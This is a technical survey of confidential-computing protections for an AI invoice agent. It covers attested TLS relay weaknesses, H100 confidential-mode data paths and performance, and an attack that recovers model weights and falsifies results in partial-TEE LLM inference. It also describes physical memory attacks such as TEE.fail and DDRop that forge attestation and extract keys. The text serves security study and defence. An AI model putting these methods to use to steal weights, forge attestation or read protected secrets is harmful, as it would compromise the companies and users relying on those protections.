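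The Internet-Draft counts 14 published advisories and vulnerability records, but these cover fewer than 14 distinct flaws. Three entries record the same Cocos AI flaw in different databases, and five describe much the same fault in different Privasys packages. The draft also compares the 7.5 score with lower scores for hardware attacks and concludes that attested TLS is among the weakest links in confidential computing. This comparison is shaky because two of the hardware attacks listed have no score. Better support comes from people in the standards community who reproduced the results, some with their own formal models and a working demonstration.

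### Does a private key have to leak?

In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) is less worried about relay attacks. Sakurai accepts that a report containing only a nonce is weak. If the report also contains session data such as the server's certificate, a relay succeeds only if the attacker obtains the matching private key or the hardware's attestation key. Sakurai argues that, under the usual assumptions about TEEs, obtaining either key requires physical access to the machine.

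Sardar and colleagues agree with Sakurai that the attacker needs a key when the report covers the server's public key, but they disagree about how the attacker might get one. Sakurai excludes leaks through faulty software, arguing that bugs in the protected program are not the TEE's responsibility. Sardar and colleagues include those leaks, along with keys that someone else supplies to the server and keys that an attacker can predict. They cite a flaw that could make some AMD Zen 5 processors return insufficiently random numbers while signalling success. Restoring an old copy of a random-number generator's state can also make it repeat a key. None of this would be visible in a valid report, because the hardware signs whatever value the CVM supplies without checking how the CVM made it.

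Sakurai's exclusion is hard to accept for the invoice agent. Sakurai is right that a relay requires the temporary key, but a physical attack is not the only way to get it. The agent's CVM runs programs that open documents from strangers, and a memory-disclosure bug in one of them could expose the key.

### Proving whose machine is answering

Sakurai's remedy adds a second certificate to ordinary attestation. The organization that manages the machine issues this certificate by signing the server processor's unique identifier with its own key. The same identifier appears in the attestation report or in the manufacturer's certificates. The client first verifies the report, then checks that this identifier matches the one in the organization's certificate. A diverted connection fails this check if the other machine belongs to someone else. The organization can also revoke the certificate of a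 machine that it sells or believes to be compromised, without waiting for the manufacturer.

The check works across Intel, AMD and Arm hardware. Sakurai found that it added 5.2 milliseconds (36 per cent) to each verification on Intel TDX and 5.5 milliseconds on SGX. The Arm test used an emulator because no production hardware was available. Intel and AMD have related schemes, but Intel's covers only its own processors, and AMD's is intended for cloud providers.

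TEE Anchor counters relay attacks less directly, as it is meant to keep attackers away from machines where they could physically extract a key. If a software bug leaks the key instead, the attacker can relay a report from the company's real server, and the identifier in that report will match. A binding that contains only a nonce has the same weakness.

The remedy also depends on who signs. For a rented server, the signer would normally be the cloud provider, which also operates the host. The company would have to trust the provider to keep its own staff from attacking the hardware, even though the reason to use a TEE is to be protected from the provider. TEE Anchor is therefore most useful to a company that trusts its provider's building security but worries about being diverted to a machine elsewhere.

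### TLSLatch: holding the data until the check passes

Gu and colleagues' TLSLatch ties the report to the key exchange of the current connection. A program inside the CVM watches for the server's public value Y = g^y and asks the hardware to sign a report containing

b = Hash( server role ‖ type of key exchange ‖ Y )

The client computes the same hash from the Y it received. Meanwhile, a gate on the client's computer lets the opening message through but holds back everything after it. If the report is valid and the hashes match, the gate releases the held data and the connection continues as ordinary TLS. Otherwise, it discards the data, so the bank login never leaves the company. Neither the application nor its TLS software has to change.

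TLSLatch also keeps the server's ordinary certificate, which RA-TLS and TLS-a drop. An attacker who steals only the certificate's key can't read the request, because the shared secret depends on y, which stays in the CVM. An attacker who uses a different y has no attestation report that matches it. To divert a connection, the attacker would need both the certificate's key and a compromised TEE that the client accepts.

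Gu and colleagues support this with a written proof resting on four assumptions, one of which is that y never leaves protected memory. A leaked private value would therefore defeat TLSLatch, as it would Sakurai's stronger bindings. But the server generates a new y for each connection, so a leak exposes only that connection. Sardar and colleagues argue that a binding needs a shared secret to stop relay attacks, and TLSLatch's binding contains only a public value. The two groups want different guarantees. The ProVerif rule requires client and server to link a report to the same secret, while Gu and colleagues' proof requires only that the attacker cannot read the data.

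The proof covers new connections but not TLS shortcuts that resume an earlier session or send data in the opening message. Once a connection passes the check, it stays approved until it closes, and later requests on it do not trigger a new report. The system also has a batch mode, which has less overhead because it checks many connections together afterwards. By the time a check fails, the agent may already have received and used the bank login.

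On Hygon CVM hardware, TLSLatch completed 1-kilobyte requests in 57 to 66 per cent less time than a design that runs the application's TLS connection inside a second attested tunnel.

### PRA-TLS: checking the program that calls the enclave

PRA-TLS deals with a related gap in Intel SGX, where an ordinary program outside the enclave calls the enclave. If the company kept the bank login in an enclave, a malicious program could call the enclave with a false account number, and the enclave's report would still be valid.

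Sasaki and colleagues add a trusted background program that measures the calling application each time. A Trusted Platform Module, a separate security chip, signs a record of the software the machine started with. Both this record and the application's measurement include the verifier's nonce.

A malicious application could still pass the request to a clean machine and return that machine's answer. To detect this, the background program uses its own enclave to encrypt the nonce with a key derived from the processor. The application's enclave derives the same key only if it is on the same machine, so an answer from another machine does not match.

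Sasaki and colleagues used Tamarin, another symbolic tool, to verify that the protocol resists replay, tampering, forgery and relay under their attack model. The model treats the TLS connection as a secure channel and omits the enclave's attestation, relying on earlier formal work on RA-TLS. The proof therefore does not rule out diversion attacks, which occur in that layer. PRA-TLS also relies on the Linux kernel, which SGX is designed to treat as hostile, and assumes nobody can alter it after startup, so the proof does not cover a host operator who controls the kernel.

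### What a symbolic proof leaves out

A symbolic proof covers every sequence of messages that its rules allow, including any number of simultaneous connections, which testing cannot do. Its conclusion applies only to those rules, not to the product. The *Identity Crisis* model assumes that the client already has the correct measurements and the manufacturer's genuine public keys, and that the hardware measured the code properly. It excludes changes to the machine between the check and the use of its result. Such symbolic models also omit timing and message sizes.

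Programming errors can be worse than the protocol flaws. In August 2026, Cocos AI disclosed that its software could accept an AMD report whose binding field was empty or missing. The advisory has a severity score of 9.1, higher than the relay attack's. A model in which the client always compares the binding would not reveal this mistake. The same month, Edgeless Systems disclosed another critical flaw, in which automatically generated policies failed to detect some substituted software images, so the protocol could work correctly and still approve the wrong program.

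A proof that no attack exists holds only as far as the model matches the real product. An attack found in a model depends less on that match, because engineers can try its sequence of messages on the product itself. Attestation after the handshake had no known attacks in April 2026, but its formal analysis was still under way.

### Chains of agents

All these protocols connect one client to one server. Suppose the supplier's billing agent gets the account number from a bookkeeping agent and sends it to the invoice agent. The invoice agent can verify the billing agent with a new nonce and a report bound to the current connection. This identifies the code that sent the message, but it doesn't verify the bookkeeping agent, which may run outside a TEE. The billing agent may never have verified the bookkeeping agent either, or may have done so last week and cached the result.

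Forwarding the bookkeeping agent's report would not solve this. The report is bound to the connection between the bookkeeping agent and the billing agent, and the invoice agent cannot check that binding because it is not part of the connection. It therefore cannot distinguish an honest agent passing on a report from an attacker relaying one. The invoice agent could instead contact every agent in the chain directly, but it would need permission from each owner and a list of expected measurements.

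Forough and colleagues list attestation across chains of agents as an open problem. Omega, one of the systems they compare, attaches a cryptographic commitment to the sender's whole software configuration to each message, and the recipient can check it before letting the sender join a shared task. The commitment identifies the software that sent the message, but the recipient also needs to know which earlier agents influenced the content and whether their attestation reports were current.

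Another approach is to let one service do the checking. In *C8s* (2026), a design for running groups of protected programs, a central issuer gives certificates to programs that pass attestation, and the programs accept one another's certificates. This avoids a separate attestation between every pair, but an attacker who takes over the issuer can impersonate any of the programs. The issuer runs in its own CVM, which the operator verifies by hand when setting it up. If a chain spans companies, the supplier and its customer would need to trust each other's issuers or agree on one.

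Even if every link in a chain passes attestation, an agent may have lacked the authority to do what it did. Sardar and colleagues point out that when agents work for different parties, evidence of an agent's technical state does not show that its permissions fit the task. The supplier's billing agent could run approved code on a genuine, correctly identified machine and still have no right to change the account number.

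## Reverse engineering: data moving between CPU and GPU

After the company verifies its invoice agent and sends it the bank login, the agent can start work. Its CVM holds the invoice and the contract in private memory, but the model runs on a GPU connected over PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and its add-on devices. The host operator can watch and alter the traffic on that connection. Earlier researchers showed that an eavesdropper on an unencrypted PCIe link can reconstruct a neural network from the traffic.

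NVIDIA's confidential mode encrypts traffic between the CPU and GPU, but the company has published little about how. Outsiders therefore rely on reverse engineering, working out the design by watching the product run and reading whatever code is public. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2025) examines the H100's confidential mode this way and is separate from the TLSLatch work.

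### From private memory to the GPU and back

When the H100 starts, it checks NVIDIA's signature on each piece of its firmware before running it. The NVIDIA driver inside the CVM then opens an encrypted session with the GPU System Processor (GSP), a small processor on the GPU that manages its resources. The two sides agree on a master secret and derive 44 keys from it. Six keys protect traffic with the GSP, and six protect commands and data sent to a security processor called SEC2. The other 32 belong to eight copy engines, which move data in and out of the GPU's memory. Each copy engine has different keys for each direction, with one set for the driver and another for ordinary programs.

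In confidential mode, the GPU also blocks the host from reading its compute protected region (CPR), which takes up most of the GPU's memory. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confidential LLM Inference* that the H100 does not encrypt its memory, so the CPR depends on a firewall alone. Reading the memory directly would require opening the package that holds both it and the processor. Gu and colleagues exclude such attacks from their threat model because the attacks are difficult and would probably destroy the chip.

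Before sending any data, the CVM checks an attestation report from the GPU. The GPU signs the report with a key it derives from its firmware measurements and a secret fixed in the chip at manufacture. The report has 64 measurement records, which the verifier compares with reference values from NVIDIA. If they match, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state.

The prompt, containing the invoice and the contract, then makes this journey:

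1. The CVM encrypts the prompt in private memory with a copy engine's key for incoming data.
2. It writes the ciphertext to a staging buffer in shared memory.
3. The copy engine fetches the ciphertext, checks that nobody has changed it, and decrypts it into the CPR.
4. The model computes on the plain data inside the CPR.
5. The copy engine encrypts the answer with its key for outgoing data and writes it to a staging buffer, and the CVM copies the answer into private memory and decrypts it.

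Once a part of the GPU has computed on data in the CPR, it cannot access memory outside the CPR. A program running on that part therefore cannot copy the prompt to memory the host can read.

To stop the host from replaying the ciphertext of an old invoice, the encryption includes a counter:

(ciphertext, tag) = Encrypt( key, counter, data )

The sender and the receiver each keep a copy of the counter and increase it after every message. Suppose the host saves message 7 and sends it when the GPU expects message 12. The GPU checks the tag using 12, finds a mismatch, and rejects the message. Several channels may share one copy engine's keys, but each channel has its own counters for each direction.

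### How the researchers looked inside

Gu and colleagues used a server with AMD processors, SEV-SNP and eight H100s, but its software supported only one GPU per CVM in confidential mode. NVIDIA publishes the source code of its main driver and of the driver that manages addresses shared by the CPU and GPU. The researchers added code to both to record what the drivers sent to the GPU and which keys they used. They also read the staging buffers from the hypervisor, as a hostile host would.

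CUDA, the NVIDIA software through which programs use the GPU, is closed-source. The researchers observed it indirectly by replacing OpenSSL, the encryption library it calls, with a version that recorded every call. The GPU's firmware is also closed-source, so they inferred what it does from the traffic and from NVIDIA's patents. Sources sometimes conflict. For example, the patents describe SEC2 as the processor that switches on confidential mode, but an NVIDIA talk attributes this to a different processor.

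A host normally controls a GPU through registers, small storage locations that hold its settings and status. To test the firewall, the researchers also read the H100's entire 16-megabyte register space, about 4.2 million fields, with confidential mode off and then on. The share of fields that returned a nonzero value fell from 7.94 per cent with the mode off to 0.02 per cent, or 1,042 fields, with it on, when 99.78 per cent returned zero. NVIDIA says it leaves some registers open so that the host can manage the GPU, but it has not documented what most of them do. The scan therefore shows that the host can read these fields, but not that they contain anything sensitive.

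### Six data paths

Gu and colleagues found six data paths between the CVM and the GPU. The table separates what they observed from what they think a host might do with it.

| Path | Confirmed | Suspected |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP | The host can read queue headers, pointers and addresses | The host could skip, repeat or reorder commands |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | Large transfers take longer than small ones | The host could infer the size of a transfer |
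| Reports of memory faults | The host can see a pointer that moves at each fault | Little risk, because faults are rare |
| Unified virtual memory | The host can read the start-up queue, its pointer and its completion signals | The host could redirect SEC2, though signatures should stop forged commands |
| Memory scrubbing | The host can read the erase commands and completion signals | The host could forge a completion signal |
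| CUDA | Programs fetch the expected keys | Unknown, because the driver is closed |

The driver sends commands to the GSP through a queue in shared memory, and the GSP replies through another. They encrypt the commands and replies but not the headers, which show each message's sequence number and how many queue slots it fills. The researchers matched the traffic against 1,588 command types from NVIDIA's development kit. When a command fills more than one slot, the number of slots is often enough to identify it. The host can therefore follow some of the work of managing the GPU.

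The host can also see and change the queues' read and write pointers. Gu and colleagues argue that changing them could make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands, even though the host cannot decrypt the commands. They do not report doing this to a running GPU, and they leave open whether the sequence number would reveal a command that arrived out of order.

The timing result comes from 4,394 memory transfers between the driver and the GSP over the life of one CVM (453 reads and 3,941 writes). Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, because the fixed time needed to send the command exceeded the time needed to move the data. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. A host that could time transfers this accurately could tell large ones from small ones. However, the researchers measured from inside the CVM and did not recover any secret this way. They recommend making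 every transfer take the same time or adding random delays.

Fault reports are better protected. When a program uses an invalid address, the GSP encrypts a report of the error and places it in a buffer for the driver. The host sees only a pointer, stored in one of the readable registers, that moves when a new report arrives.

Unified virtual memory lets the CPU and GPU share one set of addresses while a driver moves data between them. NVIDIA's Grace Hopper chip has a related feature that moves frequently used data to the GPU, and *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) reports two side channels in it. In the H100's confidential mode, the driver first sends SEC2 a signed set of start-up commands, which create 16 pairs of protected channels. Later commands travel through these channels encrypted, and their queues stay inside the CPR. The start-up queue stays unencrypted in shared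 memory. A host could try to point SEC2 at its own commands, but SEC2 should reject any that lack a valid signature.

Scrubbing means overwriting GPU memory when a program no longer needs it, so that nobody can recover the old contents. SEC2 does the scrubbing and checks a signature on every erase command. It can decrypt data but not encrypt it, so it uses an unprotected signal to report that it has finished. A forged signal could make the driver treat a block of memory as erased when it was not. The researchers confirmed that the signal is unprotected but do not report forging one.

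The CUDA path matters most to the invoice agent because it carries the prompt, the model's weights and the program code. Gu and colleagues know least about this path. They saw CUDA fetch keys for SEC2 and the copy engines, but they call their account of how CUDA uses those keys "reasoned speculation". Later evidence supports part of that account. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, copied 8.25 gibibytes out of a newer GPU and recorded decryption calls covering 8.44 gibibytes. Bulk data evidently crosses the link encrypted, but these totals cannot show whether a small item, such as a program's settings, crosses unencrypted.

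The confirmed leaks show the host how the driver manages the GPU, but none exposes the text of a prompt. The most serious possibilities, such as reordered commands, remain untested. The researchers reported all their findings to NVIDIA. Their results apply to driver versions 550 and 570 on a single GPU, and later drivers may behave differently.

### Several GPUs, and GPUs with direct access

A large model may need several GPUs, which exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's own interconnect. For Hopper, the H100's generation, NVIDIA offers a mode called Protected PCIe. The NVIDIA release notes for driver 580 list a configuration that gives a CVM eight Hopper GPUs and the four switches between them. Protected PCIe encrypts traffic between CPU and GPU but leaves NVLink unencrypted for speed, so anyone who can tap the links between the GPUs can read the model's intermediate results.

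Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, encrypts NVLink. Chrapek and colleagues write that it also encrypts the GPU's memory, but they could not test this because no cloud company yet offered the B100, a Blackwell GPU, in confidential mode. On four B200s, Asad and Grunseid found that encryption reduced bandwidth by 11 to 18 per cent for direct copies and raised the delay for small writes from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. They put the loss of bandwidth at about 10 per cent when the GPUs combine their results, but their figures for the most common such operation fall from 185 to 156 gigabytes a second, or nearly 16 per cent.

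Blackwell GPUs still use staging buffers. TDX Connect and SEV-TIO, the planned schemes for giving devices direct access to a CVM's private memory, would remove these buffers. Both rely on the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP). Software would no longer have to encrypt each item separately, so programmers would have fewer chances to leave one unencrypted. Queue headers and completion signals could also move out of shared memory, which would close several of the leaks in the table.

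Direct access requires the CVM to trust the GPU more. A compromised GPU can currently reach only what the CVM puts in shared memory, but with direct access it could also read private memory. Customers can check AMD's attestation report to see whether the feature is present before relying on it.

Few customers can use it yet. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA's driver 590 supported only staging buffers on both Hopper and Blackwell. *CVM-Store*, an October 2026 paper on confidential storage, still describes TDISP as "not yet widely commercially available".

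### What confidential mode costs

The slowdown matters for security because an operator who finds confidential mode too slow may turn it off. NVIDIA puts the slowdown at 2 per cent in its July 2026 post, *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. Independent figures range from almost nothing to 39 per cent. Some of the higher ones come from *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), by Wang, Waqas and Smith of Mozilla.

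| Study | Hardware | Workload | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100 | 7-billion-parameter model | 4.4 to 7.5% less throughput |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | 7- and 30-billion-parameter models | 15 and 17% less throughput; 21.8 and 27.8% longer wait for the first token |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | 8-billion-parameter model, standard software | 34 to 39% less throughput |
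| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | 72-billion-parameter model, modified software | Under 1% in most tests, 6.5% at worst |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four or eight B200s | 229-billion-parameter model, long answers | 1.5% on four, about 3% on eight |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training | 11 to 13% more time, or 24% with a lower-precision number format |

Wang and colleagues report throughput losses of 17.7 and 21.1 per cent, but these are percentages of the slower throughput in confidential mode. The table gives losses as percentages of normal throughput, as Asad and Grunseid do.

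The GPU computes at almost the same speed in either mode, and the delay comes from communication. A model produces text one token at a time, and for each step the CPU sends the GPU a series of commands. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode raised the cost of submitting one command from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. This gives a simple estimate:

extra time per step ≈ number of commands × 12 microseconds

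In one test, a 9-billion-parameter model needed about 185 commands per step. The formula predicts 2.2 milliseconds of extra time per step, and the measured figure was 2.28, which made each step about 50 per cent longer. The same delay matters less with larger batches, which serve more requests in each step. In a synthetic test with 181 separate commands, the extra time was 3.7 milliseconds, or about 20 microseconds per command, so the formula's 12 microseconds is best treated as a minimum. Recording the commands in advance and submitting them as a single unit cut the overhead in that test from 141 per cent to 4 per cent.

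The 39 per cent loss has a different cause. Standard software copies each new token back to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next step, but in confidential mode the GPU has to wait for the copy to finish. Moving the copying to a separate thread removed most of this delay. The table's comparison exaggerates the improvement, however, because the 72-billion-parameter model takes longer to compute each step than the 8-billion-parameter one, which makes any fixed delay a smaller share of the total. Wang and colleagues did not measure where the time went on their H100, so it is unclear whether the same fix would help there.

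With several GPUs, encrypted NVLink traffic becomes the main source of overhead. Splitting each layer across GPUs means they must repeatedly combine partial results, especially while they process the prompt. On eight B200s, throughput for requests with 1,024 input tokens fell by 14.4 per cent when the answer was 256 tokens long, but by only about 1 to 4 per cent when it was 2,048.

This is a problem for the invoice agent, which reads a long contract and writes a short payment order. With 256-token answers and the attention part of each layer split across two GPUs, the loss rose from 9.0 per cent at about 4,000 tokens of input to 14.5 per cent at 32,000. In a system that kept attention on single GPUs, the loss instead fell from 11.1 to 1.9 per cent as the input grew. That system also ran a different model, so the layout may not explain the whole difference.

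A small model can avoid moving data between CPU and GPU by running on the CPU. Chrapek and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model running inside a TDX CVM on one processor had 5.5 to 10.7 per cent lower throughput than on the bare machine. For small batches, generating the same text on a confidential GPU cost up to twice as much. But a 70-billion-parameter model spread over two processors took more than 200 milliseconds per token, which is slower than an average person reads.

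### Models only partly inside the TEE

Many machines have an ordinary GPU with no confidential mode. For these, researchers have designed systems that keep a small, sensitive part of the work in a CPU's TEE and send the rest to the unprotected GPU. TEESlice and CMIF, both covered in the survey by Forough and colleagues, work this way. TEESlice relies on the finding that private information is concentrated in a few of a model's layers. CMIF, whose TEE is on the user's own machine, replaces sensitive words with others of similar meaning, chosen partly at random, before sending anything out. That may work for a chat, but the invoice agent needs a supplier's exact account number to pay it.

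Other designs disguise the data they send to the GPU. Suppose the TEE needs to multiply a list of numbers a by a table of weights W. It adds a random mask m to a, and the GPU returns

(a + m)W = aW + mW

The TEE subtracts mW to get the answer. In TransLinkGuard (TLG), a design of this kind, the weights on the GPU are also in scrambled order, and the TEE applies a matching secret shuffle to the masked numbers. Someone who copies the weights without knowing the shuffle cannot use them.

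Calculating mW for a new mask takes as much work as the multiplication the TEE wanted to avoid. A tempting shortcut is to prepare a few masks n₁ to n₁₀ in advance, store their products with W, and mix them in new random proportions each time:

m = α₁n₁ + … + α₁₀n₁₀

mW = α₁(n₁W) + … + α₁₀(n₁₀W)

*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) shows that making masks by mixing stored ones defeats the protection. In LLaMA-3 8B, each mask is a list of 14,336 numbers. Truly random masks could point in any direction in a 14,336-dimensional space, but mixtures of ten stored masks always stay within the same ten-dimensional subspace.

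The host controls the GPU, so it can choose the numbers that the GPU hands to the TEE for masking. If it hands over zeros, the TEE returns a shuffled mask with nothing added to it. Slightly more than ten such replies reveal all ten dimensions. If the columns of a matrix Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span those dimensions, then the matrix

C = I − QQᵀ

turns every shuffled mask into zero. With the masks gone, the host can submit lists containing a single 1 and see where the shuffle moves it. Once it knows the shuffle, it can put the weights back in order.

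This took 6.2 minutes for one layer of LLaMA-3 8B and 100.7 minutes for one layer of a 405-billion-parameter model. Forough and colleagues give six minutes for the entire smaller model, but that figure covers only one layer. At that rate, all 32 layers would take a little over three hours, which is still a short time to steal a model. The rebuilt model matched the original's score of 82.34 per cent on a mathematics test. It ran at 240 tokens a second instead of 18 because it no longer needed the TEE.

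A similar attack works against Soter and TSQP, which hide test questions with known answers among the real work so that the TEE can detect false results from the GPU. These questions are also mixtures of a few stored ones, so the host can identify them by comparing two sets of requests and finding what the sets have in common. It can then answer the test questions correctly and falsify all other results.

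Simple repairs do not stop the attack. Storing more masks only makes it take proportionally longer, and mixing a random subset each time only forces the host to collect more samples. Using a new random mask for every calculation stops the attack, but it made the system 37 to 55 times slower. In a typical case, the wait for the first token rose from 3.61 to 187 seconds.

Saini and colleagues ran the attacks on their own simulations of TLG and Soter and assumed the TEE was perfect. They say TLG would need the shortcut to handle large models, so their result applies to a version of TLG that uses it. They did not attack TEESlice or CMIF.

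The invoice agent avoids this weakness because its entire model runs inside the CPR. If the company moved to a cheaper, partly protected system, it would also need to check whose secrets that system protects. Soter disguises the owner's weights but sends the customer's data to the GPU unmasked, so the host could read the invoice in numerical form without an attack.

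## Laboratory attacks on memory hardware

Before the invoice reaches the GPU, the CVM keeps it in the server's main memory, on modules that anyone who opens the case can unplug. The processor encrypts this memory, so someone who taps the wires to a module sees only ciphertext. Since late 2024, however, researchers have shown that an attacker with this physical access can steal keys, alter a running CVM or forge its attestation report. These attacks prove that the tested machines are vulnerable, but they do not show how often real data centres are attacked this way.

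### Encrypted but not current

Server processors encrypt each block of memory using a key and the block's physical address:

ciphertext = Encrypt( key, address, data )

Including the address in the encryption makes the same data look different at different addresses. But the encryption doesn't change over time, so writing the same value to the same address twice produces the same ciphertext. An eavesdropper can therefore recognize repeated values, and an attacker who tampers with memory can make the processor accept old ones.

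*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) compares encrypted memory without freshness checks to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates. If an update never reaches memory, the processor detects no fault, because the old ciphertext is still valid for that key and address.

Intel TDX has an optional mode that adds authentication codes to memory, but these codes do not guarantee freshness either. An attacker can restore an old block together with its old code, and the two will still match.

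To detect old data, the processor can add a counter that goes up with every write:

ciphertext = Encrypt( key, address, counter, data )

The counters also have to be safe from replay, and there are too many to keep on the chip. The processor can store them in ordinary memory under a Merkle tree. Each node in the tree authenticates several nodes below it, and only the top node stays on the chip. Checking one block may require checking a node at every level.

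Intel's original SGX, designed for personal computers, used such a tree. *MemTrust* (2026), a design for protecting the memory of AI systems, gives SGX's protected memory limit as 128 to 512 megabytes. A processor typically handles memory in blocks of 64 bytes, so 512 megabytes contain about 8 million blocks and a terabyte contains about 17 billion. If each node covers eight others, the larger memory needs a tree of about 12 levels instead of 8, and each level can add another memory access.

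Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) write in *TEE.fail* that Intel changed its encryption to raise the memory limit from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. Intel has since discontinued the older SGX, partly because of its performance, according to Sakurai. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a general trend towards very low overhead, even when this weakens resistance to physical attacks. An agent built on a large model could not fit in 512 megabytes, so it needs one of the newer designs.

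### Three attacks on older memory

BadRAM, an attack presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2025, exploits a small chip on each memory module that stores the module's capacity for the processor to read. If an attacker changes the stored value, the processor uses addresses beyond the module's real capacity. Such an address, called an alias, can lead to the same memory cell as another address.

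The BadRAM attack makes a memory module report a false size, so that two addresses lead to the same memory. On AMD processors, the ownership table blocks the hypervisor from writing to a confidential virtual machine's (CVM's) page at its usual address, but the hypervisor can still write to it through the second address, called an alias. It can then save the CVM's ciphertext and put it back later. BadRAM forged SEV-SNP attestation this way. Changing the reported size normally takes brief physical access to the module, but some modules leave the setting unlocked, so software can change it. Intel and AMD responded with firmware that checks for aliases when the machine starts.

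Battering RAM gets past this check with an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot and costs less than $50. The interposer behaves normally during startup, then creates aliases while the machine is running. It works on DDR4 memory, the generation before the current DDR5. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, reports that the attack could read and write plaintext in SGX enclaves and falsify attestation for SEV-SNP virtual machines. The enclaves on an SGX server share one memory key, so an attacker's enclave can decrypt another enclave's ciphertext if that ciphertext appears at an aliased address.

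WireTap also targets DDR4 memory, but it only observes memory traffic and does not alter it. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, puts the cost at less than $1,000 and the time at under 45 minutes. The WireTap researchers obtained a signing key and forged SGX reports that Intel's verification library accepted. They demonstrated the attack against four blockchain networks. On the test version of one, Secret Network, a forged report was enough to join the network and receive its secret seed.

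### TEE.fail: stealing the key that signs reports

Current TDX servers use DDR5, which is faster and harder to tap than earlier memory. Earlier work had estimated that monitoring a server's memory would cost about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues did so for less than $1,000 with second-hand equipment, tweezers and a soldering iron. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) says that the attack takes three minutes and that the attacker must also compromise the operating system's kernel.

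Chuang and colleagues could watch only one memory channel, but an Intel server needs at least 16 to run TDX or SGX. They worked out which addresses belong to which module and changed the host's operating system so that the data they wanted went through that channel. They also forced the processor to fetch the data from memory instead of its cache, and controlled the protected program's execution to match their recordings.

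Their target was the calculation that signs an attestation report, which uses a secret number k. To save time, a program can process k in groups of w bits and look up a prepared value for each group:

R = T[ next w bits of k ]

The table T has 2ʷ entries. With groups of four bits, it has 16 entries, and anyone who learns which entry the program used learns four bits of k. Chuang and colleagues recorded the ciphertexts of the entries, then matched the ciphertext of R to one of them at each step. They recovered an Intel signing key from a single signature.

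Constant-time code, which cryptographers already write so that running time does not depend on the secret, does not prevent this attack, because the program still writes R to memory and the same value can still produce a recognizable ciphertext.

Attestation for SGX and TDX relies on an Intel-signed enclave that holds a certification key for the machine. Chuang and colleagues extracted that key from a fully updated machine and used it to certify attestation keys of their own. They could then use any computer to sign SGX or TDX reports with any contents. A company that checked such a report's signature, measurement and firmware version would find nothing wrong.

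The AMD result was more limited. On a Zen 5 processor, Chuang and colleagues extracted a signing key from OpenSSL, a common encryption library, running inside a CVM. AMD's ciphertext hiding was on, but it stops only the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory, not someone tapping the memory wires. They did not report extracting AMD's attestation key. Sakurai explains that SGX and TDX hold attestation keys in main memory, where an interposer can reach them.

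If the invoice agent ran on AMD hardware, the attacker might still obtain the private key for its encrypted connections. An attacker needs this key for the stronger relay attacks that Sardar and colleagues found.

### What a forged CPU report means for the GPU

A customer using a confidential GPU has to check two reports. On the system that Asad and Grunseid tested, these are a TDX report on the CVM and NVIDIA's report on the GPU, which come from different manufacturers and have different signing keys. The GPU on that system releases its session keys only after the chain of checks succeeds.

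Chuang and colleagues did not need NVIDIA's key to present a valid GPU report. Such a report proves that a genuine GPU is in confidential mode, but the customer relies on the code in the CVM to check that this GPU is doing the work. An attacker who can forge the TDX report can replace that code with a program that obtains a valid GPU report from another computer and presents it as its own.

The researchers tested this on two applications built with dstack, a toolkit for running packaged software in TDX: one that hosts programming notebooks and one that serves as a front end for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any TEE protection. The researchers told SecurityWeek that NVIDIA's confidential computing uses confidential virtual machines (CVMs) as its trust anchor.

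An impostor of the invoice agent would have two valid reports. The company would send it the bank login and the key to the document store, then upload invoices to an ordinary server with an ordinary GPU. The H100's firewall and encrypted transfers would not protect the company's data, because it would never reach an H100.

### DDRop: making writes disappear

TEE.fail only reads memory traffic, and it slows the memory down, which makes the attack easier to notice. DDRop interferes with the traffic at DDR5's full speed. De Meulemeester and colleagues presented DDRop at the ACM's CCS conference in 2026 and put the cost of parts at $159 for one interposer and its controller, assuming an order of ten and excluding research and assembly.

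DDR5 sends commands in a different format from DDR4, so the aliasing used in Battering RAM is no longer practical. Instead, DDRop introduces an error into a write command and blocks the memory module's warning about it. The module discards the command, and the processor continues as though the write had succeeded. An attacker needs brief physical access once to install the board, and can do the rest in software without exploiting a bug in the victim's CVM.

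On TDX, DDRop first targets the tables that determine which physical memory a CVM can access. Intel's TDX module encrypts these tables under the CVM's key. When the hypervisor supplies memory for a new table, the module fills it with empty entries. DDRop drops those writes, leaving ciphertext that the attacker prepared earlier. This ciphertext decrypts to entries the attacker chose, which in every attempt gave a CVM under the attacker's control access to any physical address.

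The attacker can next aim at the victim's debug setting. In normal use, the setting stops the hypervisor from reading the CVM's memory with debug commands. The attacker's CVM can overwrite the setting, but the two CVMs have different keys, so whatever it writes becomes random noise when the TDX module decrypts it. The noise has a 50 per cent chance of switching debug mode on. If the attempts are independent, the chance of success within n attempts is

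P = 1 − (1/2)ⁿ

or about 97 per cent after five.

The hypervisor can then copy the victim's memory as plaintext and restore the original ciphertext. The victim keeps running and its attestation status does not change. This could expose the invoice agent's bank login, its document key and every contract in memory, even if the company had verified the right CVM.

The second demonstration targets a CVM that the attacker owns. The CVM's control data are encrypted under its own key, so the attacker can write them directly instead of relying on random noise. De Meulemeester and colleagues replaced the launch measurement of a rogue CVM with that of a legitimate program. The TDX module then issued a valid report containing the false measurement. An altered invoice agent could use such a report to obtain the company's secrets.

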